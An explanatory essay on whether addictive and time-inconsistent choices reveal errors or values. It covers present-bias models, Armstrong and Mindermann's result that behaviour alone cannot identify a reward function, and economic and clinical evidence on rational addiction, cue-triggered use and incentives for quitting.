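# Addiction, akrasia and time inconsistency: telling biases from values

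## Why the same choices can show an error or a value

In addiction, akrasia and time inconsistency, people seem to act against themselves. Addicted people keep taking a drug despite harm that others, and often they themselves, think too great. Akrasia, a Greek word philosophers still use, means acting freely against one's own judgement of what is best. Time inconsistency, an economists' term, means ranking two options one way in advance and the other way when the moment comes, without having learned anything new. The fields that study such conduct share a difficulty, which is that a person who smokes every day may be doing what they value or failing to do it, and a complete record of their smoking often fits both readings. Anyone who uses another person's choices to decide how to act for them has to pick one reading.

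A person's values are what their choices would serve if no errors affected those choices. A bias is a systematic error in turning values into choices. Random errors are a lesser problem because they go in all directions and tend to cancel out over many choices. A bias pushes in the same direction each time, so it produces the same pattern of choices as a preference would. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe mistakes as actions that people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. This definition is a useful start, but it doesn't fit some smokers well.

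Computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, represent the distinction between values and errors with a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, higher for what the person wants more. The planner turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's foresight, laziness and miscalculation. An observer sees only the behaviour, and the question is whether the reward function is identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it uniquely.

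### Present bias

One much-used model of a planner with a bias in it is a two-parameter formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, built their account of self-control on it:

U_t = u_t + beta × (delta × u_{t+1} + delta² × u_{t+2} + delta³ × u_{t+3} + …)

Here u_t is how well things go for the person in period t, and U_t is the total the person tries to maximize when choosing in period t. The factor delta, at most 1, represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of a good or bad outcome by the same proportion for each further period of delay. Beta is a single extra weight on everything later than now. If beta is 1, the person ranks two dated options the same way whenever they choose, but the ranking can flip if beta is below 1.

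O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, both dates are in the future, so beta reduces the weight of both equally, and nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, the seven hours count in full while the eight are still multiplied by beta, so anyone whose beta is below 7/8 puts the work off (assuming delta is 1).

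A naive person does not foresee their own present bias and expects tomorrow's self to share today's preferences, while a sophisticated person foresees it fully. Only sophisticated people have a reason to restrict their own options in advance, and O'Donoghue and Rabin read alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as signs of some sophistication. They suspect that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, since smokers who lack the willpower to quit today keep predicting they will have it tomorrow. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, based a theory of saving on the sophisticated person's motive, in which a present-biased consumer gains from holding wealth in an asset that takes time to sell. Ericson and Laibson (2018) describe a wider class of "present-focused preferences" that includes present bias, and people who have them need not reverse their rankings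 or want to restrict themselves.

### Ann and Ben

Suppose a cigarette costs c and gives pleasure p now, but does harm h later. If delta is 1, a person smokes when p − c is greater than beta × h. Ann has no present bias and Ben has some.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pleasure now, p | 10 | 7.6 |
| Harm later, h | 8 | 8 |
| Harm as felt at the moment of smoking, beta × h | 8 | 5.6 |
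| Price below which they smoke, p − beta × h | 2 | 2 |
| Pleasure minus harm at full weight, p − h | 2 | −0.4 |

Ann and Ben both smoke at any price below 2 and refuse at any price above it. These are spot choices, choices that a person makes with the option at hand, and even forty years of receipts would be identical for the two of them. Ben enjoys smoking less than Ann does, but he appears just as keen because he gives less weight to the bill.

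Receipts identify only a smoker's cutoff price, so they can't show whether smoking benefits them. If the harm is 8, everyone for whom p equals 2 + 8 × beta has the same cutoff, whatever their beta. But their net gain from a free cigarette is 8 × beta − 6, which is positive if beta is above 0.75 and negative if it is below.

An observer can predict some behaviour without knowing which person is Ann and which is Ben. If a tax raises the price from 1 to 2.50, both stop smoking. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a more general finding that some predictions about behaviour in changed conditions hold even when rewards, beliefs and patience are only partly identifiable, though other predictions, and conclusions about welfare, can depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. The observer does need to know who is who to judge whether the tax helps each of them.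 At a price of 1, Ann was gaining 1 from each cigarette, which the tax takes away, while Ben was losing 1.40, which it spares him.

An advance choice, made today for a later date, distinguishes Ann from Ben. Suppose we offer each of them a free cigarette to be delivered tomorrow. The pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so beta multiplies both, and the choice depends only on whether p is greater than h. Ann orders the cigarette. Ben declines it, although he will smoke the same free cigarette if somebody offers it to him tomorrow. A sophisticated Ben would pay up to 0.28 today (0.7 × 0.4) to make sure that nobody does. A naive Ben sees no need to, because he expects to refuse.

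News about the harm could also separate them. Suppose a leaflet convinces both that the harm is 9, not 8. Ann's cutoff falls by 1, to 1. Ben's falls by only 0.7, to 1.3, because he discounts the extra harm along with the rest. An observer could infer beta from the size of the drop, but only by knowing what harm each of them perceived before and after. A drop of 0.7 fits both a beta of 0.7 in someone who fully believed the leaflet and a beta of 1 in someone whose estimate of the harm rose by only 0.7.

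Researchers often close this gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call rational expectations, or by treating the rewards as known and inferring the beliefs. Neither approach fits tobacco well. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), suggest that sixteen-year-olds who are not yet addicted may underestimate what addiction will do to their later preferences. If they do, an observer who assumed accurate beliefs would mistake their ignorance for a taste for smoking.

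Ben turns down tomorrow's cigarette today, but smokes it when tomorrow comes. His choices show two rankings, and the fact that he made one choice in advance does not establish that it reflects his values. Calling beta a bias means siding with the earlier ranking. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that welfare comparisons are in principle problematic for people whose preferences disagree across time. In most situations, they consider it natural to take the long-run view, which is what a fully informed person would wish now about their future behaviour. That may well be right, but it is a judgement they bring to the data. A sophisticated Ben knows exactly what the cigarette will do to him and smokes it anyway, so he does not make a mistake in the sense Köszegi and Rabin describe.

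### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how far an observer could get with perfect data but no such judgement. Their observer knows every situation, every available action and the odds of what follows. The observer also knows the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including those with advance orders and odd prices. Further watching would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every act. The observer must then decompose the policy into a planner and a reward function. A pair is compatible if the planner, applied to the reward function, yields the policy.

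Their starting theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Ben's reward function could therefore be a loathing of tobacco or a passion for stamps, because either one, with the right planner, would have him smoke below 2 and decline tomorrow's order.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but the result is more serious than older puzzles about inferring rewards. In those puzzles, even an observer who knows that the planner is optimal, or optimal with some noise, cannot recover the reward function exactly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard statement: if you add to the reward a bonus that depends only on the present situation and subtract the discounted bonus expected in the next one, the additions cancel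 along the way and behavior stays the same. But every reward function in that family recommends the same course of action in the environment where the person was observed. When the planner is unknown, the candidate reward functions recommend opposite things, and observing the person in more environments need not help.

A helper's regret is the gap between what the best policy would earn on the person's true reward function and what the helper's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, however cautious, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the largest possible. They compare this problem to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without an extra premise. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, which can't be computed without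 first assuming how likely each planner is.

### Why the simplest explanation does not win

Endless theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually cope by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this habit fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and they exhibit three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate. Applied to Ben, these are:

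- An indifferent planner with an empty reward function. Ben wants nothing whatever, and smokes below 2 the way a thermostat clicks.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. Ben wants at each moment precisely what he does, and he never errs.
- The same planner and reward function with both signs reversed. Ben hates everything he does and unfailingly picks it.

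Each of these three degenerate pairs is just the policy plus a few lines of code. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because running the pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy. All three are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length, and a preference for short programs gives no reason to reject them.

Reversing signs also works on sensible accounts. Suppose Ben really prefers his health but overweights the present. We can negate the reward function in this account and also negate the planner, so that it treats any reward function it receives as its opposite. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same. In the new account, Ben wants to harm his health and pursues that goal badly, and the program is barely longer than before. A helper who believed this account would do the reverse of what Ben really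 wants.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Simplicity leads the observer away from the sensible pair only if that pair is clearly more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture with informal support. A sensible pair must describe every bias exactly, including, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts a person's bid for chocolate and why it seems to shift the bid for wine less. Judgements of what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and people change their own with the order of the questions, so the policy does not determine them.

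All this suggests that the sensible pair is long, but it does not quite show that there is a shorter way to produce the same policy. Brains are complicated, and the shortest program for Ben's conduct might include something like wants and a faulty planner. In that case, the simplest explanation would be closer to the truth than the conjecture allows, although its sign-reversed twin would still differ by only a few symbols.

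Changing the measure of simplicity does little to solve the problem. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the degenerate pairs remain competitive. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes those three pairs but allows mixtures of them. All such measures also depend on the programming language, and somebody could always design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. However, according to an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plain-language version of the argument, the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggestive for other complexity penalties.

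Readers of that version replied that a few common-sense facts rule out the absurd pairs. One of them had made a sandwich with a kitchen knife that morning, and argued that this was enough to reject any reward function on which the same person wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that each such fact removes candidates, but he thought many wrong candidates simpler than the right one would remain. He also thought that a list of facts long enough to remove them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The commenter thought a modest data set might be enough, but Armstrong wanted to see the constraints spelled out before he would believe it.

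That dispute is about how much we must assume beyond the behaviour itself. Both of them accept that we must assume something, since the sandwich is evidence against a wish to be stabbed only if we already assume that people do not generally work against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a premise about the planner or the reward function that observation cannot supply.

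Examining a person's reasoning as well as her choices does not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell the cases apart by whether her reasoning relies on the cards or on Bob's manner. But the observer would first have to decide which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that decision also rests on assumptions.

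### What an assumption buys

The theorem does not rule out success for an observer who makes assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions, with enough data, will let an observer infer the rest. People often agree when they judge one another's errors, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

If we assume that choices made a day ahead express a person's values, an observer can learn whether smoking benefits Ann and Ben by varying the price of tomorrow's cigarette, payable on delivery. Ann orders at any price below 2, while Ben orders only if someone pays him more than 0.4, so p − h is 2 for Ann and −0.4 for Ben. Smoking therefore makes Ann better off and Ben worse off, which the observer can tell without knowing the harm, h. Ben's cutoff is 2 on the spot and −0.4 in advance, and the difference of 2.4 equals (1 − beta) × h. If the observer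 also knows that h is 8, they can calculate that beta is 0.7 and p is 7.6.

Economists had reached both halves of this position earlier. Kőszegi and Rabin argued in 2007 that choices alone can never reveal welfare, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational people, because a person may care about which options were available as well as which one they chose. They also showed that choices can reveal preferences and mistakes together if the analyst adds a modest assumption. In their example, the assumption is that how much people value money doesn't depend on how a coin lands. After three heads in a row, a person picks a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She accepts $5 less on the smaller prize to have the larger one on tails, so she evidently thinks tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Suppose the prizes are fruit instead,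 and after three heads she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges, and an observer who knows about her fallacy can conclude that she likes oranges better.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) applies much the same idea to machine learning. It accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes using behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known to learn how to infer reward from behaviour. For Ben, that might mean estimating his beta from how he spreads paid work over a week and applying it to cigarettes, on the assumption that he makes the same errors in both.

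A strong assumption can also make an inference precise but wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall fades with time, the observer can in general infer only which action the learner likes best in each situation. If the observer assumes noisy rationality, meaning that the learner is more likely to choose better options and rarely makes serious mistakes, there are general guarantees on how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. According to the paper, however, this assumption ignores the limits of human reasoning. For example, an observer who had only Ben's receipts, took him for noisily rational, knew the harm to be 8 and gave it full weight would infer a pleasure of 10, and so mistake him for Ann.

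Assumptions that look reasonable can also conflict in practice. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for identifying choices that a person could improve on: documenting specific misconceptions, asking how confident people are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. In experiments on risky choice, the methods identified different choices as improvable and had conflicting implications about which attitudes to risk were legitimate, so the assumption behind each method needs as much scrutiny as the data.

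When a person's conduct, such as smoking, could show either an error or a value, there are three main ways to decide between the two readings. The first is to use a population prior. The observer starts with odds on the person's biases and values, based on what researchers know of people in general, and adjusts them in light of the person's own choices. The second is an endorsement test, which counts a desire as a value only if the person approves of it under stated conditions, such as being calm and well informed. The third is to look for acts that reveal meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own desires or future choices. A smoker reveals one by paying for a commitment device that restricts or penalises their later smoking.

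## Addiction: three models of the same consumption

In the example of Ann and Ben, smoking on Monday changed neither the pleasure nor the harm of smoking on Tuesday. Addiction is harder to model because past use changes what present use is worth. Economists have explained the resulting behaviour as a consistent plan, as a plan repeatedly disrupted by present bias, and as a series of mistakes triggered by cues. All three accounts can fit the same record of consumption, but they differ on whether the person benefits from consuming.

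### A harmful habit as a consistent plan

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Becker and Murphy claimed that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational. They meant that addicted people have stable preferences, look ahead and follow a consistent plan. These people may still care very little about the future, because the theory sets no limit on their impatience.

The model keeps track of a stock of past use, S. If a person uses an amount a in one period, and a fraction d of the old stock wears off, then in a simple version:

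S_next = (1 − d) × S + a

For a harmful drug, a larger stock of past use makes her worse off at any given level of current use, which is a form of tolerance. It also increases how much she gains from using more, so the more she has used, the more she wants to use. Psychologists call this reinforcement.

Suppose Clara decides once a year whether to smoke, and her stock depends only on what she did last year. The table shows how well the current year goes for her, after she has paid for any cigarettes.

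| | She did not smoke last year | She smoked last year |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes this year | 3 | −1 |
| She abstains this year | 0 | −6 |
| Difference that smoking makes | 3 | 5 |

Clara has no present bias, and her delta is 0.8 a year. If she has never smoked, taking it up for good would bring her 3 this year and −1 in every later year. The later years add up to −4 after discounting, so the total is −1. Never smoking is worth 0, so she doesn't start. But if she already smokes, carrying on for good is worth −5 and quitting is worth −6, so she carries on. Her tastes are the same in both cases and only her history differs.

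Now suppose that Clara has never smoked, and that a bad year raises the value of her first year of smoking from 3 to 5. Taking it up for good is now worth 1, so she starts, knowing that she will still be smoking long after the bad year ends. Becker and Murphy use this reasoning to explain how peer pressure in adolescence, or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, could permanently hook a rational person. They also use it to answer critics who said that rational addicts ought to be happy. They reply that many people become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be unhappier still if someone stopped them from using. Clara is at −5 once the bad year is over, but an enforced ban would put her at −6.

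In the full model, the amount used varies smoothly. Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if using more now leads her to use more later. Reinforcement alone does not guarantee this, because a planner also sees that each addition to a large stock does more harm than the last. She weighs the value of a cigarette against its full price, which is the market price plus the future harm. Past use raises present use only if

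(r + 2d) × A > B

r is the rate at which she discounts the future, and d is again the rate at which past use wears off. A is how much a larger stock adds to the value of one more cigarette, and B is how much faster the harm grows as the stock gets larger. The condition implies that impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions. If the left side is large enough, some levels of use become unstable, so consumption that starts just above such a level climbs, and consumption that starts just below it falls to zero. The model therefore predicts that highly addictive drugs have few light users and that people end strong addictions abruptly.

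As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite smokers' response to news about the health risks. By one estimate they cite, consumption per head was down by 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third in the same period, although the young are supposedly the least patient. These declines are good evidence against complete short-sightedness, at least among those who quit. They do not show that smokers are free of present bias, because Ben would have responded to the report too, though less than Ann.

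### The same habit with present bias

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, kept the stock of past use and added present bias (beta). Suppose cigarettes become more expensive, so a year of smoking is worth 0.5 less to Clara than before. If she already smokes, each further year is now worth −1.5. The table compares her options with and without present bias.

| What Clara does | Beta 1 | Beta 0.8 |
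|---|---|---|
| Quits now | −6 | −6 |
| Smokes this year and quits next year | −6.3 | −5.34 |
| Smokes for good | −7.5 | −6.3 |

With no present bias, Clara quits at once. With a beta of 0.8, she would rather smoke for one more year and then quit. If she is naive, she expects to do that, but next year she faces the same choice and puts off quitting again. She never quits, although smoking for good is the worst of her options in both columns of the table. If she is sophisticated, she knows that one year's delay may turn into several. With these numbers, she would accept a wait of up to six years but would rather quit now than wait seven, so she eventually quits.

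The example agrees with O'Donoghue and Rabin's more general finding, in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (2002), that awareness of one's future self-control problems can reduce or increase overconsumption, depending on the circumstances. Their analysis suggests that, in realistic circumstances, present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only if the person is partly unaware of the bias.

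Consistent planners and present-biased people also differ in what help they would pay for. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less pleasant. A consistent planner might buy a nicotine patch, but she has no reason to arrange a penalty for smoking.

### Why smokers cut down before a tax rise

The theory of rational addiction predicts that a smoker will cut down before an expected price rise. If she knows that she will smoke less next month because of the higher price, a cigarette today is worth less to her, since it adds to a habit she is about to reduce. Becker, Grossman and Murphy reported such an effect in 1994, using annual cigarette sales in US states.

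Gruber and Köszegi found that result fragile. Legislatures enacted only 8 of the 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance, so smokers could seldom have known next year's price. When they allowed each state its own time trend, the effect changed sign. Sales are also a poor measure of smoking because people stock up. California announced in November 1988 that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell back to about 6.

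Their own test looked at smoking in the months after a state enacted a tax rise but before the rise took effect. They used birth certificates, which since 1989 have recorded how much each mother smokes. A typical state had about 5,300 births a month. In the months before they had to pay the higher tax, mothers smoked about 0.18 per cent less for each 1 per cent that it would add to the price. Women who have just given birth are not typical smokers, and the estimate is imprecise, but smokers who ignored the future would not have reacted.

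A present-biased smoker would also cut down before an expected price rise. She expects to smoke less next month, which makes today's cigarette worth less to her, and beta reduces the weight she gives next month without removing it. Gruber and Köszegi therefore conclude that tests of this kind cannot distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's. In principle, comparing how smokers respond to price changes one month and two months ahead would identify beta. But Gruber and Köszegi's estimate for all the months together was only 2.3 times its standard error, so they could not divide the data further.

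A smoker who doesn't cut down before a price rise may still be looking ahead. Suppose Clara has no present bias and learns this year that cigarettes will cost more from next year. Quitting now is worth −6 to her, while smoking for one more year at the old price and then quitting is worth −5.8, so she waits. Gruber and Köszegi note the same result in an early model by O'Donoghue and Rabin, where people either use a drug or don't. The drop in smoking before a price rise depends on people being able to cut down gradually.

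### How far the recommended taxes differ

If smokers are rational addicts, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm that smokers do to other people. A widely cited estimate put that harm at 33 cents a pack, excluding second-hand smoke and low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, the harm they do to themselves is also a reason. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that harm at $30.45 a pack, counting only early death. They valued a year at the end of a smoker's life at $99,110 and assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early.

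They then calculated a tax for sophisticated smokers with a beta of 0.9, which reduces the weight of everything beyond the current month by a tenth. A tenth of $30.45 is about $3.05, but the right tax is lower because sophisticated smokers already hold back in order to influence their later choices. With delta equal to 1, the formula is:

tax = (1 − beta) × H × [1 − (1 − d)(1 + L)] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 + (1 − beta) × L)]

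H is the harm per pack, and L is how strongly the stock of past smoking drives present smoking. If d is 0.6 and L is 0.7, the tax is $1.70. Other values gave taxes between $0.33 and $2.89. The lowest figure assumed that smokers adjust to new prices more slowly than they did in the data, so Gruber and Köszegi put the minimum at roughly a dollar, on top of any tax for harm to others. The average combined state and federal tax at the time was 65 cents. The tax would have to be higher still for naive smokers.

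The extra tax of a dollar or more depends on a beta that Gruber and Köszegi took from laboratory studies of patience, not from their data on smoking. Someone could accept all their evidence about tax announcements and still set beta to 1, which would eliminate the extra tax. They also chose, like O'Donoghue and Rabin, to judge welfare by the person's long-run preferences.

Gruber and Köszegi show that a small tax on cigarettes makes a smoker better off by her own ranking at every moment of her life, provided that the government returns the revenue to smokers. At each moment, she has already chosen the amount she thinks best, so smoking slightly less then makes her almost no worse off, and she gains noticeably from smoking slightly less at every later moment. An observer can therefore recommend the tax without siding with her earlier ranking against her later one, but must still believe that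 beta is below 1.

### Use as a mistake that cues set off

Ben smokes because he prefers to at that moment. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), allowed for drug use that does not follow from any preference. In their model, a person starts each period in a cold mode, weighing all the consequences properly and without present bias. She first chooses how to spend the period. She can go where she is likely to meet cues for drug use, such as a bar or certain friends, give something up to avoid them, or enter rehabilitation.

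Cues may then push her into a hot mode, in which she uses the drug regardless of the consequences or her preferences. This becomes more likely the more she has used, because past use makes her more sensitive to cues. If she stays in the cold mode, she decides whether to use in the ordinary way. She knows this and plans around it. She may cross the road to avoid a bar, or use the drug while in the cold mode because she expects to give in later anyway.

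Bernheim and Rangel base the hot mode on research into how the brain learns to predict rewards. They argue that addictive drugs interfere with this learning, so that cues produce an exaggerated forecast of how good the drug will be. They therefore call use in the hot mode a mistake, and they take the person's values from her cold mode. If the probability of entering the hot mode is zero, their model reduces to the rational addiction model, in which the person is a consistent planner with a stock of past use.

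An observer who sees only consumption can't tell how high that probability is. Someone who drinks on six days out of ten may have entered the hot mode on all six, or on two of them and chosen to drink on the other four. Her response to prices doesn't settle the question either. In the cold mode she looks ahead, so a higher price gives her a reason to avoid bars, and the announcement of a tax rise gives her a reason to start avoiding them now. Her total consumption can therefore fall even if nothing deters her once a cue has triggered the hot mode.

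The policy advice is different again, because a tax cannot stop someone in the hot mode and so partly just takes money from people who are already in trouble. Bernheim and Rangel see more promise in helping people avoid cues and get treatment. Limits on advertising remove some cues, and vivid warnings on packets might counteract others.

Calling addictive use a mistake can also suggest that it resembles other mistakes. Khalil (2008), in *Are addictions “biases and errors” in the rational decision process?*, argues that a related theory by Redish and colleagues does not distinguish addictions from errors such as overconfidence. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because an overconfident investor may change her mind when she sees the figures, but Bernheim and Rangel's addict already understands her problem.

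### Attempts to separate the models

Demand data have been most useful for ruling out the idea that smokers ignore the future. Chaloupka rejected that idea using a US health survey in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990), before the tests with tax announcements. It is harder to tell whether smokers who consider the future are also present-biased. *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), also by Gruber and Köszegi, claims only that the available evidence fits time inconsistency at least as well as it fits rational addiction.

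Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020), in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, tried to go further with a Russian household survey that followed the same people from 2006 to 2018. Their main estimates use 22,346 observations on 5,789 smokers aged 22 to 74. They related the number of cigarettes a person smoked per day to the same figure a year earlier and a year later, and to the price in all three years.

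For a consistent planner, next year's smoking should influence this year's delta times as much as last year's does. Present bias would reduce that influence further. Piccoli and Tiezzi estimated delta separately, by comparing the effects of next year's and last year's prices. An extra cigarette a day last year went with 0.393 more this year, and an extra one next year with 0.358 more, a ratio of 0.91. The price comparison gave a delta of 0.92, so delta alone could explain the weaker influence of next year's smoking, and the test did not reject time consistency (p = 0.99). A second test, which Gruber and Köszegi had proposed but could not run, did not reject it either (p = 0.125).

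This is weaker evidence for consistent planning than it may seem. The estimate of delta is the ratio of two price effects, 0.069 and 0.075, whose standard errors are about half their size. Unless the errors in the estimates offset one another, the test had little chance of detecting even a beta of 0.7. Piccoli and Tiezzi also report 0.992 as an upper bound on beta, which doesn't rule out a much lower value.

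The study leaves out sophisticated people and many of those who quit, who are some of the people who matter most. Its test compares consistent planners only with naive people, because sophisticated people need a different equation. Piccoli and Tiezzi lost many quitters by keeping only people who were smoking and whom they could observe for three years running. Their data are also annual, and a smoker who gives extra weight to the next ten minutes may look quite consistent from year to year. Their result is a reason to doubt that naive present bias has large effects on yearly smoking in this group, but it is little evidence on whether people like Ben exist.

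In *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, Fehr and Zych (1998) avoided the problem of unknown preferences by giving their subjects a known set of preferences. They paid 25 business students in Vienna according to a version of Becker and Murphy's model. In each of 30 periods, the students decided how many units of a good to buy. Each purchase earned them money at once but reduced what later purchases would earn. The students had a full table of payoffs, did exercises on the future costs of buying and practised for half an hour before playing for money. Since the reward function was known, any shortfall from the maximum earnings had to come from the students' planning.

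The students bought too much in almost every period, even allowing for the effects of their own earlier mistakes, and on average lost 27.9 per cent of what they could have earned. They stopped overbuying only in the last few periods, when few future costs remained. Fehr and Zych suggest that people underestimate costs that are small and spread over many periods, while the immediate benefit is obvious. A smoker could make the same error, which is neither present bias nor a response to cues. The experiment shows that people can overconsume an addictive good even when their preferences are consistent and they know exactly what those preferences are. But the students were trading tokens and were not addicted, so it can't show how much real drug use comes from this error.

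Another approach is to ask whether smokers feel better off when cigarettes cost more. A tax should make rational addicts worse off, as it did Ann, but it may benefit smokers like Ben. Leicester and Levell, in *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015), examined this using British panel data from 1991 to 2008. Their findings give some support to the view that tobacco taxes benefit smokers. This favours present bias or cue-triggered mistakes over rational addiction, but only if reported well-being measures how well smokers' lives are going by their own values.

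### Evidence against irresistible compulsion

Modest rewards can lead addicted people to abstain for longer. This would not happen if every act of use came from an irresistible desire, which is how people often describe addiction. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994), Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people the same counselling, but gave half of them vouchers, exchangeable for goods, when their urine was free of cocaine. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, against 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest period of unbroken abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks, against 6.0 for the others.

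Payments also work for smokers who are not in a clinic. In *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (2009), Volpp and colleagues offered employees of a large American company up to $750 for taking a course and staying off cigarettes. After nine to twelve months, 14.7 per cent of those with the offer had stopped smoking, compared with 5.0 per cent of those without it. Six months later, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent. In the 2025 update of their Cochrane review *Incentives for smoking cessation*, Notley and colleagues found that rewards made people about one and a half times as likely to be abstinent after six months or more.

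These trials are strong evidence that many addicted people, though not necessarily all, can abstain when they have an additional reason to. Most employees offered $750 kept smoking, perhaps because the money was too little or because they couldn't stop. The trials are also consistent with a strict version of Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode, in which a person at times cannot resist, provided that she has enough control in between. A voucher could then work by persuading her to stay away from her dealer in the first place.

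The trials are consistent with rational addiction, because a reward for abstaining in effect raises the price of using, and Becker and Murphy expect addicted people to respond to prices. They cite a finding that even small changes in US liquor taxes have a large effect on deaths from liver cirrhosis, most of which are due to heavy drinking. As they say, either heavy drinkers cut down or fewer people become heavy drinkers, and only the first would count against compulsion. In their model, a temporary payment can also have lasting effects if it reduces the stock of past use enough for the habit to die out.

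Many people also recover without treatment. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, in *Probability and predictors of remission from lifetime nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (2011), used a national US survey to estimate how long dependence lasts. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine were in remission within about five years of becoming dependent. For alcohol, half were in remission within about 14 years, and for nicotine, within about 26. Kelly and colleagues, in *Prevalence and pathways of recovery from drug and alcohol problems in the United States population* (2017), used another national survey and found that 46 per cent of people who had overcome a drug or alcohol problem had done so without treatment, medication or a support group. Such surveys miss people who died or were in prison, and they depend on memory, so they probably make recovery look more common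 than it is.

The best-known case is American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Robins and colleagues tracked them after they returned home and found that only about 12 per cent became addicted again within three years. Becker and Murphy add that others moved from drugs to alcohol. The soldiers' recovery counts against the idea that addiction makes a desire permanently irresistible. It does not show which of the other accounts is right, because the men left behind both the stress that made heroin attractive and the cues they associated with it.

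### Evidence against contented choice

If addicted people were carrying out a plan that suited them, their forecasts of their own use should be right on average. Gruber and Köszegi report that, among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who had expected to continue, so their expectations did not predict whether they would quit. These results are difficult to reconcile with accurate foresight, though they may show ignorance of addiction more than present bias.

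According to the same article, the average adult smoker in America tried to quit every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week. A consistent planner might behave like this to find out how hard quitting is, but Gruber and Köszegi think it implausible that smokers learn so slowly, especially as eight in ten say they want to stop.

Brain research raises a different doubt, about whether people take a drug because they enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that wanting and liking depend on different brain systems. By wanting they mean the pull that a drug or its cues exert on a person, and by liking the pleasure of taking it. Their incentive-sensitisation theory holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive in some people, which increases wanting but not liking. In their 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory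 of Addiction 30 Years On*, they concluded that the theory had held up well.

Much of that evidence comes from rats. Researchers measure how much rats like sugar by their facial reactions to it, which resemble those of human babies. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine no longer seek food, but they react to sugar on the tongue as before. Rats with extra dopamine activity work harder for sugar when they meet a cue for it, without appearing to like it more. There is some evidence in humans too. In a very small study, *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991), Lamb and colleagues found that former heroin users would not work for a placebo but would work for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no more effect from it than from the placebo.

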